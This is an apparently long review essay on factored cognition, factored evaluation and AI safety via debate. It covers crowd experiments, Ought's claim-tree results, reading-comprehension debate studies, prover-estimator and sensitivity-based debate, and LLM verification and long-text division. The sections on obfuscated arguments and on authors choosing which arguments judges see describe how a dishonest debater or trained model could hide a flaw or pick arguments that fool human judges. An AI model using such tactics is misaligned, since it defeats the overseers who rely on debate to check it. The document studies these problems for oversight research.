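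The experts had a different problem from the workers looking for the bomb. A designer who notices that the planned product won't work already has an important piece of global context, but lacks permission to change the plan, or a way to tell someone who can. Showing them more of the project would not help much if they still had to finish the original task.

1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists several changes the researchers proposed. Workers could press a "panic button" when the plan needed changing, or send a task back to an earlier stage. Project managers could watch the workflow and respond. Workers could learn how the whole workflow was structured and what it assumed. The manager would act as a coordinator, and the workflow description would give workers a shared overview, but a panic button would only need somebody to read the complaints.

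Explaining the workflow to workers is probably not enough. In *Dropping the Baton*, workers knew that other people had produced their input and that later workers would use their results, and many still made little effort. But their written explanations sometimes identified what was missing from the input. A pipeline that sent those comments back would have made some use of what the workers already knew.

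The case against fixed workflows applies less strongly to Ought's tree. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the person at the top asks subquestions one at a time, so they can change the plan as they learn. A worker who receives a bad question can also say so in the answer. But in a deep tree, that objection may have to pass through several write-ups, any of which could leave it out, before it reaches someone who can change the relevant part of the plan.

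### What better workers would leave unsolved

Poor work and a badly designed extraction step are enough to explain why the crowd that saw all fifteen documents failed. The two people in its second step had the document about the Exchange and the one that explained the alias. A careful reader with enough time could have connected them, so the division of the documents did not cause this failure.

The division of work was at least partly to blame for the failures when workers saw one document at a time. Suppose a conscientious worker knows the four terrorists' real names and reads about Devon Citopper, a vending-machine operator with a pass to a famous building. Nothing in the instructions connects him to the plot. An experienced analyst might know enough to keep the document anyway, because someone with that access could be important. But keeping every such document would produce many false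 leads.

The missing context, however, was a single line: "Devon Citopper is Joed Shearper." In a first round, the worker who read the document revealing the alias could add that line to a list. In a second round, everyone could check their document against the longer list, and the worker with the document about the Exchange would have a reason to keep it. Nobody would need to read more than one document and the list. A program could even find the matching names.

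This is probably the most promising repair for factored cognition to try on the bomb plot, because it needs a shared overview and a second round but no one who reads everything. It still depends on careful work in the first round. The crowd that saw one document at a time did not extract the information about aliases, even though some workers had the right document, so the designers would probably have to ask for aliases explicitly. Using their general knowledge of mysteries in this way seems reasonable for a method that people could reuse on many cases.

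A list of suspects' names would not help with the snow and the hot wall in the story of the burning flat, because neither would match a name. Workers would need to suspect that the temperature of the officers' hands had affected what the officers felt, and then ask what each officer had touched. Careful workers with a good interface could answer that question from separate passages, but there is no guarantee that any of them would think to ask it.

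## Can judges who see one step at a time evaluate an argument?

Once somebody realises that the snow and the hot wall explain the two officers' memories, other people only have to check the explanation, which is usually easier than finding it. Factored evaluation divides the checking among judges who each see only one part of an argument. Ought hoped that judges who knew nothing about a subject could eventually spot-check experts' arguments this way.

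Ought tested the idea with film reviews in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020. An expert read a Roger Ebert review and wrote a "root claim" about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert read the same review and chose quotes that undermined the argument.

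Some judges saw the root claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Neither group saw the review. At least four people judged each step. The procedure accepted a root claim only if every step passed.

This divides much less of the work than the crowd experiments did, because two people who had read everything decided what each judge would see.

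### A case with a gap in it

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims about the reviewer, who supposedly:

1. emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history;
2. emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism;
3. described its politically charged reception;
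4. was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

This case has five steps. In each of four, judges compare one subclaim with the quotes. In the fifth, judges assume the four subclaims are true and decide whether they establish the root claim.

The film makes political statements and the reviewer is excited that it is spreading, but no subclaim connects the excitement to the politics. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic view of history. The judges missed the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and there was no sentence to quote that would show the reviewer never praised the spread of a political message.

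A judge could have noticed this gap by reading five sentences closely, without seeing the review. Only the review reveals what excited the reviewer, but a judge can see that the case is incomplete without knowing this. So I would blame the judges and the format here more than the lack of an overview. Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims supported by quotes, but had not yet tried it.

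### Results that depend on two settings

Ought built 51 of these claim trees and analyzed only the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. Of the root claims in those trees, 24 were true and 25 were false. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. The depth-2 version added subclaims and had 4.2 steps on average. Judges made 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

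Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold to turn several judgments into one verdict. If four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step passes if that is above the threshold. Ought chose both settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

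| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Depths 1 and 2 differ by only one correct verdict, 33 against 34, and Ought doesn't claim a significant difference. The comparison is even less certain because the first two columns add up to 51 trees and the last to 49. Some depth-2 judges could also read more text than any depth-1 judge.

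The depth-0 column gives an idea of how much the fitting helped. Those judges had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51. Fitted settings still gave them an accuracy of 0.55, slightly better than the 0.51 from rejecting every claim.

At depth 2, other settings gave quite different results:

| Percentile | Threshold | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
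|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best settings used the 1st percentile, which is very close to the lowest judgment. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, so a single judgment below about 23% could usually cause the whole claim to be rejected. Most average judgments were above 50%, even for false claims. Perhaps only one or two judges noticed a flaw, and averaging hid their low judgments.

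The rule that one weak step is enough to reject a claim also leads judges to reject more true claims as trees grow. Suppose judges pass a sound step 85% of the time and their errors are independent. They would then accept a true claim with four sound steps 52% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. If every claim has three subclaims, such a tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and judges would have to pass each sound step 99.4% of the time to accept half of the true claims.

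### Context that would not fit in a quote

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Someone who reads only these quotes will probably picture teenagers. But the full review makes clear in several places that the activists are older and that one is a college graduate, so the reviewer was calling adults childish.

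Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Let *S* be the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full review:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The odds on the claim fall from better than 3 to 2 in favor to worse than 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review has to divide them by at least 13.5. Suppose separate hints each halve the odds. Starting from 60%, four hints lower the probability to about 9%, but one lowers it only to 43%, which would still pass Ought's 23% threshold. The second expert had 200 characters for rebuttal quotes. In some reviews a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough, but in others the hints were scattered over about 5,000.

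Better judges wouldn't fix this loss of global context, because the quotes do support the claim, but a better format might. If the second expert could write "the activists are adults", other judges could check that statement against four separate quotes, and the first judge would need only the conclusion. It helps that somebody has read the review and knows which quotes to collect.

A similar problem arose with true claims. One review describes an essentially decent woman called Ruth, who puts up with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke in traffic and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence shows much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable, and a judge who sees only one sentence can't tell that. A larger excerpt would solve this for a paragraph, but perhaps not for a reviewer who builds up an impression over a whole book.

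Ought listed the causes of the wrong verdicts reached using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, often finding several for one tree. It reports nine false claims that the procedure accepted, although its accuracy figures imply eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated. Ambiguous or figurative quotes contributed to three of the errors, and those three trees also had overly complicated steps.

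Of the 12 true claims it rejected, six had indirect or ambiguous evidence. Five of those six also had another listed cause, such as an ambiguous root claim or a badly built tree. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. So the experiment contains clear examples where cutting a text into quotes lost context, but most of the errors also had more ordinary causes.

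Ought's choice of claims probably made the task easier than usual. The experts were Ought employees, who wrote the claims and the trees together and had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had influenced them.

### Ninety seconds with a long story

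Researchers can limit the time judges have to read the source instead of removing it completely. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and questions with two possible answers. Experienced writers read each passage. For each answer, one of them wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of text to support it.

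The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it. Some had only the passage, some also had the snippets for both answers, and some had the passage, the snippets and the arguments. The snippets improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was also the one that people who had read the whole passage considered the best decoy. On those questions, Parrish and colleagues report that judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with the snippets and 71.7% with the arguments as well.

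Lack of time to read the arguments probably wasn't the reason. Judges who were given arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and a pilot with time limits from 60 to 120 seconds found very little difference. About a quarter of the judges in a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments. They had some reason to, since writers earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, but only 10 cents when the answer was right.

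*Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the arguments had failed because nobody answered them. The study added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them abstain. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges were right 74.8% of the time when they had just the passage and snippets, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments made a statistically significant difference.

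A snippet helps because someone who has read the story points the judge to the relevant page. An argument adds an interpretation of that page, which a judge often can't check without knowing the story. For example, two writers disagreed about whether a space pilot shows his humility by being surprised at his fame or by his behaviour when he receives a gold watch. Both could quote suitable lines, and choosing between their answers depends on an impression of the man formed over the whole story. Parrish and colleagues caution that their results are not strong evidence against debate in general, and questions about fiction may be an especially bad fit for it.

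### When neither side can find the mistake

So far, someone has known what was wrong with each false claim. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, an argument is wrong and everyone involved may know it, but nobody can find the faulty step.

Whether judges can evaluate an argument when they see one step at a time is a problem for debate, a method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for training AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one system breaks its claim into subclaims, the other challenges one of them, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to judge. The human sees only one path through a large tree of subclaims, so the challenger has to know which path leads to the mistake.

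A dishonest debater needs very little ingenuity to hide a mistake. Suppose *F* is false, and *A* is an unrelated statement that nobody can settle. The debater argues for *F* from two premises, *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second premise is false. If *A* is false, the first premise is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one premise is false, and nobody can tell which without settling *A*. The debater can then defend each premise with two more of the same kind.

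*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits Beth Barnes with raising the problem in 2020, when it also appeared in experiments. The paper's example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number.

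Splitting a range into ten at each of six levels produces a million small ranges. An opponent who picks one at random has a one in a million chance of finding the range that contains the smaller factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also affects iterated amplification, where H could split a question in a way that looks sensible but leaves X with subquestions it can't answer.

Checking every step would find the mistake, as long as people could judge the steps at the bottom of the tree. Ought did this, because its trees were small. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why checking every step may be impossible in the cases that matter. A short calculation by an AI may become far too long to write out once every step has to be clear to a human.

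The opponent's best evidence in the example is the quick test, which applies to the whole number and doesn't show which range is wrong. A judge who sees only one range can't use it. Factored evaluation can therefore exclude the fact that refutes an argument, even when each step can be understood without more context.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the opponent to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two systems Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. A round works roughly as follows:

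1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice gains if she has correctly predicted whether Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim was too high or too low compared with what his new estimates imply. She loses if she predicted the wrong direction.
4. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

Suppose Bob gives the current claim a 30% chance of being true and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%. If Alice said 30% was too low, she earns an amount proportional to the difference of 0.3. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

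Now suppose Alice makes ten subclaims. One of them is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick a subclaim that he has estimated wrongly, but she will probably pick a true one, and then his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to at most 0.01. Bob wins without finding the mistake because Alice can't find it either.

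Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that allows her only a small average reward for lying. Bob's strategy requires more computation than hers, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That term is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the right answers, which nobody would have in practice. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

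### Arguments that survive a few errors

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two further conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly herself, and small errors in Bob's estimates mustn't have a large effect on the conclusion. The second condition is called stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from its correct value, then:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

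A small ρ means the argument is stable. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a majority of the studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds do. To reverse the answer, somebody has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

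Ought's rule does badly by this measure. When a claim needs all of its *q* subclaims to be true, a mistake in any one of them changes the verdict. If the mistakes never coincide, their probabilities add up to *q*ε, so ρ equals *q*, and a debate has no guaranteed advantage over checking everything. The scattered hints about the activists' ages are closer to the drug studies, because several separate hints support the same conclusion and the argument could still hold without one of them. A rule that counted the hints would probably work better here than one that lets a single failure decide.

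Many solutions to mysteries are unstable because they depend on a few facts that must all be true. For example, if Devon Citopper isn't Joed Shearper, the case for the Stock Exchange largely collapses. This instability is a serious problem in a long chain of reasoning such as a mathematical proof, but a minor one when there are only two or three such facts, because judges can check them all.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a newer method that makes the stability requirement explicit. After Alice states which subclaims are true, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine next.

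Suppose the claim holds if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it. Bob can check one of these papers at random and has at least a 25% chance of catching her. But if she says that exactly 50 support it, a single error makes her wrong, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument instead.

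If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, a tree with three levels of subclaims has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 290 debates have a 99% chance. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgments only as answers to separate questions can do substantially better.

This guarantee covers each individual question, while the earlier one applied only on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already corrected their main theorem because the first version of the paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability.

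Both methods reject some true arguments. If Alice knows the answer but every way of breaking it down is too sensitive, she can't win the debate by arguing honestly. For training an AI system, rejecting a true argument is a safer mistake than accepting a lie, but it could exclude much of what experts know. An experienced detective may be right that a witness is hiding something but be unable to give twenty separate signs of it.

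The proofs also assume that people can correctly judge the claims at the bottom, but Ought's judges disagreed widely about much simpler ones. The theory doesn't explain how a small claim can keep its meaning when it is separated from the review, so the "slumming brats" problem remains.

### Checking by language models

Language models often check mathematical solutions step by step, but usually with the whole solution in view. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 test, gives the model the problem and all the steps, and tells it to mark a step as correct only if it is consistent with everything before it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same instructions for its baseline. The checker in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) also sees the later steps, so that it can understand where the solution is going, but it must judge each step by what comes before. In these methods the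 model gives a separate verdict on each step but reads the whole solution, so their success wouldn't show that a judge can evaluate a step without seeing the others.

*SymStep* (2026) illustrates why designers supply the earlier steps. In a small logic puzzle, a model correctly works out that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its final answer. The final line doesn't look wrong by itself. SymStep keeps a record of every accepted fact and compares each new one with it. A shared list of aliases would serve the same purpose in the bomb plot. In both cases, whoever checks the next step needs the recorded facts but not the reasoning behind them.

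*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) comes closer to factored evaluation, although its AI agent still works from the entire proof. The agent writes a separate file for each step, including the facts the step relies on, and may mark the step as verified only after confirming all of them. If it can neither confirm them nor find a definite flaw, it must leave the step open. Ought's judges did not have this option. A judge who suspected that something was missing could only lower a probability, and many gave the claim the benefit of the doubt, much as workers on the bomb plot trusted what earlier workers had passed on.

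Proofs are relatively easy to divide because mathematicians try to state what each step depends on, which writers of ordinary prose rarely do. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a claim taken from a text for fact-checking should be understandable without the text and should keep the meaning it had there. The quotes about kids and brats are understandable on their own but don't keep their original meaning, and a judge who sees only the quotes can't tell that it has changed.

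*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds mixed evidence on whether splitting up claims helps fact-checkers. Smaller claims can be easier to check, but splitting introduces its own errors. The best results come from material with explicit rules. For example, one system that compared financial claims with company filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

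*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a second model can direct a judge to a mistake when the judge sees the problem and the complete answer. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison, the strong model defended its answer and there was no critic.

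In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The score rose mostly because the judge rejected wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. The critic didn't help in the other two pairings, where it was hardly better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

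The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. It fits the other experiments quite well, though, since Parrish's judges also benefited from being directed to something they could check. A judge who hears a criticism such as "the program fails on this input" knows where to look and can test it without understanding everything else. Ought's second expert couldn't make a criticism like that about the Chinese film.

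### When the author chooses what judges see

A crowd usually loses a clue by accident, but someone who wants to win an argument can hide one on purpose. If the witness statements are divided at random, the decisive pair will sometimes land in the same slice. A dishonest author who controls the slices can always keep the two statements apart.

An honest author who has solved the bomb plot can instead put the line about Citopper's alias next to the line about his pass to the Stock Exchange. A judge who reads only these two lines can confirm the connection that whole crowds missed. Factored evaluation could therefore work on problems that a divided group can't solve, as long as somebody has already found the answer and wants to explain it.

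Judges' average accuracy is also misleading when authors can choose among arguments. Suppose judges accept 5% of bad arguments, and an author can write 100 different ones for the same false claim. If the judges' errors are independent, the chance that at least one argument would fool them is 99.4%. An author who knows the judges well may be able to pick it out. Training similarly pushes a model toward such arguments, because it rewards the model for whatever the judges accept.

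*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single adviser defended an answer to human judges, and the answer was wrong half the time. Judges did worse with this one-sided advice than in debates, and many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Judges are more accurate when an adviser faces an opponent, but part of the benefit may come just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that on hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 62.0% after hearing separate cases for both answers with no exchange between the two sides, and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. On easy questions, judges did almost as well with separate cases as with debate (82.2% and 82.5%).

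Elasky and colleagues point out that debate has had a clearer advantage when judges can't see the source text than when they can. Some of what looks like better judgment is therefore better access to evidence. An opponent can provide that access only if they have seen the evidence and can present it. They can quote a single missing sentence, but if the missing context is spread over 5,000 characters, they have to summarise it in a claim of their own, and the judge has to decide whether to trust the summary.

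## Do language models lose the same things when they divide a long text?

The bomb plot that three crowds failed to solve takes up 15 documents of about 400 words each. Together they come to roughly 8,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, accepts up to 272,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. That is more than thirty times the length of the whole case, so nobody would need to divide it among several models.

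Larger jobs still need to be divided, and a model can fail to make good use of a text that fits in its context window. Models also make different mistakes from crowd workers, so they may lose different things when each one is given only part of the text.

### Effort, skill and the cost of rereading

Some causes of crowd failure should almost disappear when language models do the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, surveyed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, in which the output of one call to a model affects the input to the next. The problems they found only in crowds include fatigue, the temptation to do the minimum for the money, and reluctance to change other people's work. Because a model doesn't tire of writing explanations, it would be unlikely to write nonsense about every document,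 as two crowd workers did when they received all fifteen.

Rereading is also much cheaper for language models. Workers in a context tree read everything at least twice, which helped raise the cost of rating one film to $210. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that answering a question about 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, cost an average of 14 cents with GPT-5. With models as the workers, a second round on the bomb plot, in which each worker checks its document against a list of aliases, would cost very little.

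Skill is harder to generalise about. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or surpassed crowd workers on language tasks, but labelling a text is easier than running a workflow. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried complete workflows in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, in which students rebuilt six of them with models in place of people. Success varied with the skills each step required and with how well the designers understood what models could do.

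Comparisons with crowds have also become less reliable. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that many workers on Mechanical Turk used language models when they summarised medical abstracts. A recent "human" result may therefore come partly from a model.

Small errors can still ruin a long chain of correct work. In an early experiment by EleutherAI, a research group, GPT-3 evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. On the simplest ones, writing out each step raised its accuracy from 15% to 66%. With three levels of nesting, the same method raised it from 1.6% to only 17%. In a harder version, separate calls to the model worked out the branches of each calculation and other calls combined the results. Accuracy fell from 22% with one level to 0.9% with three. Current models are far better at arithmetic, but a scheme that needs every step to be right still becomes less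 reliable with each added step.

### Copies that miss the same fact

*Dropping the Baton* recommended hiring more people to extract facts from each document. Extra copies of a model cost very little, but they may add less than extra people would.

Suppose that in 40% of cases nothing in the instructions suggests that a terrorist's job matters, so every copy of the model leaves it out. In the other cases, each copy independently misses it one time in six. Each copy then misses the job half the time overall. Three copies all miss it just over 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three independent readers with the same individual miss rate. Using a hundred copies would only lower the rate to about 40%.

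There is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that separate calls to a model miss the same things. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for ways to improve a story and got many similar suggestions, even when they reworded the request. They think people differ from one another more than a model's repeated answers do, but they did not test this systematically.

If copies make the same mistakes, their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. That would make majority voting, which many crowd systems used to catch bad work, less reliable.

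Models may also trust earlier output too readily. Some studies in the survey found that models improved their answers by checking them, but others found that models tended to stand by earlier answers even when these were wrong. In one study, a model judging a debate was more likely to agree with a debater based on the same model. A chain of copies of one model could therefore repeat a mistake about the carpet in the bomb plot, as three of four new pairs of crowd workers did.

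A different model might catch some of these mistakes, although models trained on similar data may make some of the same ones. Checking against the original text is probably better, and a designer can easily give a model access to it.

### Three crowd systems rebuilt with a model

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt three crowd systems with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and compared each with a single request to the same model. They found some of the same faults that crowds had, but dividing the work also had an advantage that the crowd studies did not highlight.

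The first system was Cascade, which sorts items into a hierarchy of categories. The model's categories were too broad at first, as the crowd's had been. The model also tried to categorise several items together when the researchers gave it eight at a time, so they switched to one at a time. They then tested the system on lists of 67 to 100 nouns.

When the model received a whole list in one request, 84% of its hierarchies left out at least one item. Across 129 hierarchies it also added 51 items that were not on the lists. The divided version left out nothing, because a program sent every item through the workflow. In other respects the two versions made similar numbers of errors. A worker who sees the whole list can evidently still lose part of it, even when the list is 100 words long. However, the divided version took about 18,900 calls to the model and 44 minutes, compared with one call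 and 24 seconds for the single request.

Soylent, the second system, shortens text by finding wordy passages, rewriting them and checking the rewrites. The model sometimes left abrupt transitions because it edited passages separately, as the original crowd had. But abrupt transitions also appeared when the researchers asked for all three steps in one request that included the whole text. So editing piece by piece may have caused the problem even when the model had the full context.

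The third system was Mechanical Novel, in which workers choose a goal for improving a story and then revise its scenes. GPT-3.5's context window was too small for the original design, so the model revised one scene at a time and used a summary of the story as its overview. Three stories repeated information. One used "she" confusingly for two characters, and another jumped to a new time and place because the model had never revised one of its scenes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues blame these problems on the scene-by-scene method and the summary.

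They also asked 200 crowd workers to compare these stories with ones the model had written in a single request. The workers preferred the divided version for originality (137 votes to 63) and overall (112 to 88), but preferred the single-request version for coherence (103 to 97) and plot (107 to 93). The last two differences are small enough to be chance, so the faults the researchers found are better evidence of a problem than the votes are. This problem is easy to fix today, because the stories averaged only 643 words and a current model can read a whole story before changing a scene.

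### When slices beat a single reading

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale with books. In 2021 OpenAI had a model summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, much like the upward phase of a context tree. BooookScore, a 2023 study, compared this method with a running summary that a model updates as it reads. The two methods resemble the tournament and the chain in the crowd experiment with psychology syllabuses.

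Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, tried to work out when any such division is worthwhile. Their system has four steps:

1. A planner model decides how to slice the text and writes instructions for the other models.
2. Worker models each read one slice and report on it.
3. A manager model combines the reports into an answer.
4. The planner may test the system on a few examples with known answers and revise its instructions.

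The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is a product of three ratios:

share kept = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The first ratio, ρ_task, compares the best answer possible from perfect reports with the ideal answer. The second, ρ_agg, compares the actual manager's answer with that best answer, still using perfect reports. The third, ρ_model, is the fraction of the score that remains when the real workers' reports replace the perfect ones. If the ratios are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system keeps their product, 0.684, of the ideal score.

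The formula helps sort the rival explanations of a crowd's failure. Careless workers lower ρ_model, and a poor method of combining reports lowers ρ_agg. But ρ_task assumes a particular way of slicing the text and a fixed format for the reports, so a low value can mean either that the designers divided the task badly or that the task needs someone to see the whole. The formula can't separate these two explanations, which were also the hardest to separate in the crowd experiments.

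One of the planner's successes, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, shows how much can depend on the instructions. Suppose one slice contains 1, 2 and 9 and another contains 5, 6 and 7. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its slice, the manager receives 2 and 6 and can't tell that 2 is the answer. The planner instead asked each worker for the *two* smallest numbers in its slice. The manager then receives 1, 2, 5 and 6 and can see that the answer is 2. The workers needed to know something about the goal, but they didn't need to know what was in the other slices.

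Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on texts of 128,000 tokens. The six tasks fell into three groups:

| Task | Effect of dividing the text |
|---|---|
| Looking up the value that belongs to a given key | Little difference |
| Finding a number by its rank, summarising, and answering two sets of questions | As good as or better than one reading |
| Naming a character whose name the researchers had hidden in a script | Worse than one reading |

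In the middle group, a weaker model reading slices could beat a stronger one that read everything at once, because accuracy fell as the input grew. But in the hidden character task, hints about the character's identity were spread across scenes, and the workers' reports did not preserve enough of them. The manager would have needed almost the whole script. Letting neighbouring slices overlap by 1,000 tokens gave mixed results, which is unsurprising if the hints are far apart.

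Slices can also be too small. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 with slices of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with slices of 2,000. It summarised best with slices of 8,000 tokens. The entire bomb plot would fit into one slice of that size, so even when a text is divided, each model may get far more context than a crowd worker had.

The study also contains a proof that dividing a text eventually works better than giving it all to a single model, once the text is long enough. The proof assumes that the single model's loss, measured as −log of the share of the score it keeps, grows more than proportionally with the text's length, while each extra slice adds at most a fixed amount to the divided system's loss. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, and the proof doesn't establish how long the text has to be. The divided system may also still score poorly. If each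 slice lowers the score by 1%, a hundred slices leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of it.

The second assumption also excludes the hardest mysteries. The number of possible connections between slices grows much faster than the number of slices, as it did for the fifteen witness statements. If a task depends on many of those connections, the loss from dividing it may not be proportional to its length.

### Asking questions about an unread text

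Xu and colleagues' workers all report upwards once. A recursive language model works top-down, more like Ought's tree, and can return to the text as often as it needs to. Zhang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. A program stores the text outside the model. A "root" model learns how long the text is, sees a short extract from the beginning, and receives instructions for reaching the rest.
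2. The root writes code that searches the text or displays parts of it.
3. The code can also cut the text into slices, ask a helper model about each one, and store the answers.
4. The root sees the beginning of whatever the code displays, then decides what to do next.
5. The process repeats until the root has stored a final answer.

The program cuts off long output so it doesn't fill the root's context window. In the version that *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes, the limit is 20,000 characters, and the instructions tell the root to send longer passages to helpers.

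The code also makes it practical to use as many assistants as Ought's thought experiment imagines. The root can write one question, then have a program send it to a thousand assistants and count or compare their answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the root and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, as the helpers. The four tests were multiple-choice questions about computer code, research questions about collections of 1,000 documents, questions that require classifying almost every entry in a long list, and questions about *pairs* of entries in such a list. The scores are out of 100:

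| Method | Code | 1,000 documents | Long list | Pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the material in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reading in one pass | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Running summary | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Root with code but no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Root with one layer of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
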